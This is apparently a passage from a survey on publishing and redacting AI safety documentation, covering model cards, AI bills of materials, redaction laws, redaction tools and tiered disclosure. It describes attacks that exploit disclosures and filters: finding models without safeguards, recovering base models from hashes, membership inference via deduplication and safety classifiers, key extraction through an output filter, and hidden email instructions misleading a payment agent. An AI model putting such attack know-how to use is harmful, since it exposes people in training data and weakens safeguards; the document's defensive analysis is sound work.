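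A single fact in a card can also help some attackers and deter others. The statement that a pharmacy assistant's classifier blocks a certain kind of message might help one attacker get around the classifier and persuade another not to try. Counting attacks alone would not separate these effects, so a useful study would record both the number of attempts and the share that succeeded.

### Bills of materials

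A bill of materials is usually more precise than a card. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that produces one automatically while a model trains. The bill records the datasets, the base model, settings such as the batch size, the software environment and the results. It also summarizes the known vulnerabilities that a scanner finds in the training software. The developer can make the whole document public.

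Buyers have good reason to want this bill of materials, because developers write model cards by hand and readers can't verify that the cards are complete or accurate. The prototype instead monitors the training itself and signs the bill, so readers can detect later changes.

For an attacker, the base model is probably the most useful entry, because it identifies a surrogate. The listed vulnerabilities are in the training environment, so an attacker who can reach only the finished product may have no way to exploit them, and the developer may have fixed them since.

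The bill contains a cryptographic hash of each file, including the base model, so a developer who wants to hide which base model they used must remove both its name and its hash. If the hash remains, an attacker can calculate the hashes of popular open models and look for a match. A hash of a private dataset reveals much less, since an attacker can't easily guess the contents of the whole file, but someone who had obtained a copy could use the hash to confirm that the copy matches the original.

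The signature covers the whole document, so a redacted copy will fail verification against the original signature, just as a tampered copy would. The platform could solve this by signing a public version as well as the full one. Readers could then verify that the public version came from the platform, but not that the missing entries were harmless.

### Finding models without safeguards

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can look for the one with the weakest protection. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, July 2026), a paper about preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, raises this as an open problem for model cards. A card that documents child-safety measures helps responsible users choose a well-protected model, but it also helps offenders find a vulnerable one.

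A privacy filter can't easily separate these two uses, because both readers need the same fact. In the pharmacy example, the developer could publish the failure rate and withhold the test prompts. Here, just stating that a model has no safeguards gives an offender the information they are looking for.

Current cards probably reveal little of this kind. Kale and colleagues examined the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a card, but only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported any evaluation aimed at child sexual abuse material. The researchers warn that a model may have safeguards that its documentation doesn't mention, so an offender who read the other seven cards would not know which models were vulnerable.

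Gaps in documentation could reveal more to offenders if disclosure became normal. A missing evaluation means little when the documentation for only two of 14 generators reports one, but it would look like a sign of a problem if the documentation for the other 13 did. A legal duty to disclose could therefore make cards more useful to offenders even if no single card became more detailed.

Offenders also have other sources. Kale and colleagues describe groups that cooperate to get around safeguards, and websites and search engines where harmful models are easy to find. They add that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models. An offender who can already get recommendations from others may gain very little from a card.

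Kale and colleagues argue the point but don't measure it. The usual experiment, deliberately generating this material to test how often a model produces it, would be illegal in the United States. Researchers could instead give people cards for models with and without some harmless restriction and see whether the cards helped them find an unrestricted model faster. This would measure how useful cards are for searching, but not how much abuse they cause.

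Despite this concern, Kale and colleagues favour more disclosure. They want lawmakers to require developers to disclose whether they filtered abuse material out of their training data, and they value the card partly because writing it gives developers a chance to check their safeguards. They also point out that a card does not stop developers from releasing models without safeguards. If developers had to add safeguards before release, there would be fewer vulnerable models for a card to reveal.

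### Redaction rules in law

Lawmakers who require developers to publish safety information have generally let them remove some of it. Such laws address the "systemic opacity in key areas" that Bommasani and colleagues found in the AI industry, including in how companies acquire data and test models before release.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report for each new model. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

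SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions, so readers should normally be able to see that a passage is missing and on what ground. By contrast, RedAct, the filter for agent traces described earlier, hides its changes, so an auditor can't tell whether a step was originally vague or the filter altered it.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information, and the privacy of employees and customers. State officials could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments brought the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, much closer to California's law.

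The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies more on summaries. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories publish summarised versions of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives fuller versions, a form of tiered access.

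These rules mostly protect the company and its system. SB 53 doesn't list personal privacy as a ground for redaction, although a developer could rely on privacy laws through the provision on legal compliance. The rules concern safety documents, so they wouldn't have filtered Proofpoint's headers, Cylance's log or the reasoning K2 Think showed users.

Redaction also gives developers a way to hide bad results. A company might call a failed test a public safety risk when it is mainly embarrassing, and the public can't compare the redacted and original versions. Brundage and colleagues accept that many security details should stay confidential, but warn that the public can rarely tell from published information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions. California's five-year rule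 at least preserves the original for anyone with the legal power to demand it.

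## Where filters fail and what they cost

In experiments, redaction tools often missed identifiers or deleted details that readers needed. Some filters revealed which records they had removed. Yet lawmakers who permit redaction assume that a developer can remove the sensitive details and leave the rest useful.

### Filters that expose what they remove

Developers usually delete duplicates from training data, partly to reduce memorisation. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that this filtering can expose the people it should protect. The filter deletes a record only when the data contains a match, so a deletion shows that the match was there.

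Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier example deletes every chat that has an exact copy and publishes the rest. A neighbour has the text of a chat between the 67-year-old man and the assistant (chat A), and wants to know whether the pharmacy kept it. He sends the same text from his own account (chat B) and later looks for it in the published file.

| Records collected | Records published | What the neighbour concludes |
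|---|---|---|
| A and B | Neither | B is missing, so A was in the data |
| B only | B | B is present, so A was not in the data |

The published file contains nothing from the man, yet the neighbour learns that his chat was in the data. If the pharmacy had removed A by hand and left B alone, the neighbour would have learned nothing.

When a developer publishes only a model, an attacker has to infer from its answers whether it was trained on the planted copy. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with 250 target images. When the filter deleted all copies, the attack identified 98.0% of the targets that were in the data and wrongly flagged 0.01% of those that weren't. The identification rate fell to 40.9% when the filter kept one copy of each image, because the planted copy sometimes survived. Without deduplication, the best attack they tested identified 6.3%, even though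 it also planted copies.

They also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing which filter the developer used. Some developers delete near-copies as well as exact ones and keep one image from each group. An attacker who didn't know the developer used this method still identified 40.9% of the targets, while one who knew and planted eight near-copies instead of one exact copy identified 90.4%. Naming the method in a data sheet could therefore raise the share of targets identified by almost 50 percentage points if the attacker can add records to the data. Knowing the exact similarity threshold matters less, because any guess from the real value of 0.90 to just under 0.95 would have been close enough.

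Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because repeated records leak so much without it. Their attack also depends on planting records, which is easier in data collected from the web than in a hospital's files.

Deduplication can also make a published privacy guarantee wrong for the whole system, even if it is correct for the training step. In another test, which used differentially private training, a single image determined whether the filter deleted 256 near-copies. The calculation for training alone gave $\varepsilon=1$, but the measured leakage implied $\varepsilon$ of at least 7.5 for the whole system. Ignoring $\delta$, that raises the limit on how much one record can change the probability of a result from a factor of 2.7 to at least 1,800.

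Filters on a running system can leak in a similar way. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, can block output that matches its training data. If it produces a passage with the filter on, the passage probably wasn't in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to estimate that collection of Copilot's training data ended in October 2021.

They then simulated a more damaging case by adding 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the blocking list of a similar filter. The model was not trained on the keys, so any leakage had to come from the filter. By observing what the filter blocked, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries on average.

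Another filter rejects images that closely resemble earlier queries from any user, because attackers often send many slight variations of one image. In a test with 2,000 images, an attacker could tell without error which ones other users had already submitted.

Later papers found leakage from other kinds of data selection. *Curation Leaks* (2026) examined the case where developers use private records only to choose public data, then train on the public data alone. The resulting models still leaked which private records had guided the choice, though differentially private versions of the selection methods reduced the leakage.

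*CoLA* (2026) reports that knowing only the selection rule, or the approximate share of records kept, can help an attacker infer which records a developer included or left out. Companies often publish such rules in product documentation.

Safety classifiers, which operators use to block harmful messages, can leak their training data. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that the most exposed examples were those where the classifier had the least confidence in the correct label. It proposes either removing these examples before training or adding noise to the classifier's scores. But removing them may make the classifier worse at judging similar messages.

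### What redaction tools miss and remove

A tool that masks every name or address also removes the ones readers need. In a report on a cyberattack, the victim's server address may identify the victim, while the attacker's server address lets other organisations block the attacker. Both addresses have the same format, so the tool can't distinguish them and masks both.

In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues tested whether language models could separate the two. They took published incident reports, averaging about 5,400 words, and inserted an invented victim's names, email addresses, internal network addresses and similar details. The final test used four reports containing 92 such values, plus ten phrases describing the victim's industry, size or region. Three models each redacted the reports under two prompts, one prioritizing the victim's privacy and the other the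 report's usefulness. The researchers ran each test three times and counted a value as removed if the model removed it at least twice.

| Model and priority | Identifiers missed, of 92 | Other values removed | Descriptive phrases removed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, privacy | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, usefulness | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, privacy | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, usefulness | 10 | 21 | 3 |
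| GLM 5.2, privacy | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| GLM 5.2, usefulness | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Vasan and colleagues conclude that the prompt putting privacy first removes too much and the one putting usefulness first removes too little. That describes GPT-5.5 well. With privacy first, 35% of what it removed identified nobody, and with usefulness first, it missed ten identifiers. But Claude Opus 4.8 made more errors of both kinds when the prompt put usefulness first. GLM 5.2 handled the identifiers almost identically under both prompts, and changed mainly in leaving nine of the ten descriptive phrases in place.

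The counts also include every wrongful removal equally, even though deleting the attacker's server address could defeat the report's purpose and deleting a stock phrase loses no useful information.

Claude missed none of the 92 values under the privacy prompt, but this doesn't prove that its output is safe to publish unchecked. One missed company name can undo all the other redactions, and the result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. The reports contained 23 values each on average, so if misses were independent, a 3% rate would leave at least one identifier in about half of them.

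All three models missed the same three internal addresses when the prompt prioritized usefulness. An internal address can expose the victim's network but also show the route the attacker took, so even with a better detector, someone would have to decide whether to remove it. Vasan and colleagues want explicit policies on which details a shared report must keep. RedAct, the trace filter described earlier, did much better with a list of protected details, which also suggests that explicit policies would help.

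People disagree about such cases too. In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled the sensitive details in 200 documents, including emails, medical forms and legal papers. They separated details that a redactor must always remove, such as passwords, from those whose sensitivity depends on context. The 85 participants in their study redacted 89.4% of the mandatory details but only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Some participants removed nearly all of the context-dependent details, while others removed hardly any.

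A tool's benchmark score is the number of mandatory details it removes, divided by the total number of mandatory details plus penalties for careless removals. For example, a tool that removes eight of ten mandatory details and deletes two harmless words scores $8/(10+2)\approx0.67$. Leaving context-dependent details in place does not lower the score. Large general-purpose models averaged 0.71 across all the documents. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small masking model, scored 0.58, tying with the best of the other small models.

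On the 48 documents in the user study, the large models averaged 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for the participants' majority decisions. A human check therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, though these participants were not trained redactors. Brynjólfsson and colleagues, who work for the networking company A10 Networks, didn't test whether anyone could identify people from the redacted documents.

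How a tool replaces a private detail can matter as much as whether it finds the detail. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) studied the transcripts that an AI agent on a user's computer sends to the company running its model. These contain file paths, email addresses and sometimes passwords. Xia and Park gave agents 200 simple work tasks and replaced private details in different ways before the transcripts reached the model.

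The four models tested completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks with raw transcripts. Replacing each private detail with a generic label reduced success to 2.5% for every model, since an agent given only "PATH" can't identify which file to open. Placeholders that named the type of detail raised success to 20.5% to 38.5%. Success with SlotGuard was 89.5% to 100%.

SlotGuard keeps the structure the agent needs. In the path to a file called "layoff_bob.pdf", it replaces the file name with a placeholder but keeps the folder name "legal" and the ending ".pdf". It replaces a password with an invented one in the same format and restores the real value only on the user's computer.

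In a separate test with 852 planted credentials, such as passwords and access keys, typed placeholders leaked 23.5% of them and SlotGuard leaked none. That is about 200 credentials over 200 sessions, and every session leaked at least one. An operator who looked only at the rate per credential could easily underestimate the problem.

The researchers planted these credentials in synthetic sessions, so the zero applies to the kinds of secrets they included. Xia and Park say that SlotGuard doesn't provide full anonymity, because the remaining folder names, formats and context can still reveal information, such as that a file is a PDF in a folder called "legal". Publishing such a transcript would expose these clues to many more people than sending it to one model provider would.

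### Recovering details from other sources

Even a tool that removes every name may leave enough description to identify someone. In the incident reports, the ten phrases gave only the victim's industry, size and region. Suppose a country has 10,000 organisations, of which one in 20 is in the right industry, one in ten is the right size and one in 25 is in the right region. If these features are independent, two organisations fit all three, and a local news story about an outage could identify the victim.

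This is also how an attacker identified a customer from a row count in the redacted agent traces described earlier. The person redacting can't fully check for this risk, because the missing information may be in someone else's files or may appear only years later.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that people can manipulate published totals, even though totals seem safer than individual reports. Their paper combines the views of 23 experts on how companies should report attacks on AI agents. A company that knows the release rules could file carefully chosen reports and combine them with the published totals to learn about a competitor's incident.

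The paper gives no worked case of this danger, but a hypothetical one is simple. Suppose a regulator publishes the number of incidents in a category only when the category has at least five reports. A company files four false reports about tampering with the memory of a payment agent. If the regulator then publishes a total of five, the company knows that someone else filed a real one. If only two companies run such agents, it also knows who. As with deduplication, how the filter treats one record depends on the others.

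Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with broad categories, each containing enough reports, and releasing totals with differential privacy. The added random noise would make it harder to learn anything from a total of five. It would also hide rare kinds of incident, which may be the ones other operators most need to hear about. Their suggestion is expert advice, not an experimental result, and nobody has measured how often the manipulation would work.

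### What readers lose

A company buying an AI system needs details about the parts around the model. In a chatbot that searches internal documents, for example, the main risk may come from who has access to the database or how long a cache keeps old text. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that documenting these parts can help trace a leak to the cache instead of the model. They also say buyers can't independently check a developer's claims when the documentation contains little about where the training data came from or how the developer cleaned it.

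Independent researchers depend most on the public version, since they have no contract with the developer and usually no legal right to see more. If a card gives a failure rate but not the test prompts, they can't repeat the test or judge whether it was too easy. They may also miss flaws that the developer's own testers didn't think to look for.

Filtering can stop an investigator from establishing what caused an incident. When an agent pays the wrong account, the payment tool may have malfunctioned, the model may have supplied the wrong account number, hidden instructions in an email may have misled the agent, or a user may have authorised the payment. A redacted trace that shows only that the agent made a payment is consistent with all four explanations. To tell these causes apart, Pustozerova and colleagues want records of the text the agent read, its reasoning, its memory, its tool calls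 and the identity under which it acted.

Regulators lose less if they can obtain the original, as California's redaction rules intend, but only if someone has kept it. Some of the text that influenced an agent may exist only briefly, so investigators can't always reconstruct it later. The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but these rules have been deferred to December 2027 or later. An attacker who changes an agent's memory gradually could go unnoticed for more than six months. Operators should therefore filter the copy they release and keep the full log under restricted access.

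Ordinary users and the people described in the data usually see only the public version. They have to trust that an auditor or regulator has read the rest and would act on a serious problem.

But some of this scrutiny would not have existed without filtering, because companies that fear exposure may report nothing. In the survey by Vasan and colleagues, 17 of 18 security practitioners named exposing private information as a difficulty in sharing attack reports. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation, where the law requires people to report safety incidents, generally protects them from punishment when they do, and requires that identifying details be removed. The loss from filtering is therefore smaller when the alternative is no report than when it is a full report.

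### Disclosure in tiers

Tiered disclosure is meant to limit these losses by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose showing test prompts, filter thresholds and bypass methods only to trusted parties. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest similar tiers for incident reports, with separate levels of detail for the public, for people who need to reproduce the incident and for courts.

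The division makes sense for many details. Patients lose almost nothing if the pharmacy withholds its blocking threshold, and the K2 Think case gives some reason to keep the exact rules behind a refusal private.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues support their proposal mainly by analogy with open-source software, where they argue that openness led to faster fixes. Language models are harder to repair than software, which weakens the analogy. The proposal includes no test of whether attackers do worse with the public tier than with the full card.

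It's also hard to separate information about a hazard from information about how to exploit it. In one example, the public record of a fixed problem in a health chatbot is titled "Model safety bypass via social/pop-culture framing". The title is general, but an attacker can learn from it what kind of request got past the safeguards. The risk is greatest for a downloadable model, since the fix doesn't reach copies that people already have.

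Data cleaning raises a similar problem. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want developers to document how they cleaned their training data and which criteria they used. But in the deduplication experiment, the attack was more than twice as successful when the attacker knew the method. If outsiders can add to a developer's training data, the developer might reasonably publish that it removed duplicates but give the exact method only to auditors.

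The proposal would also have software fill in the card from the developer's internal records, including its safety filter thresholds, and produce an internal and a public version. This would keep the card current and save work, but the public version would be safe only if someone had marked every sensitive field correctly. A mislabeled new field could reach the public with the next release.

Sharing restricted details with trusted parties also creates more places they can leak from. Suppose a developer shares its test prompts with 20 organisations, and each has a 2% chance of leaking them each year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. The developer can change a threshold after a leak, but may not be able to fix the weaknesses that the prompts exploit. Sharing with fewer organisations would reduce the risk but leave fewer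 people to find mistakes.

A test of tiered disclosure would need to measure both the effect on attackers and the loss of scrutiny. The direct test described earlier would show whether attackers do worse with the public tier. To measure the loss of scrutiny, researchers could plant known flaws in a system, then compare how many a few auditors find with the full card and how many a much larger group of outsiders finds with only the public tier.
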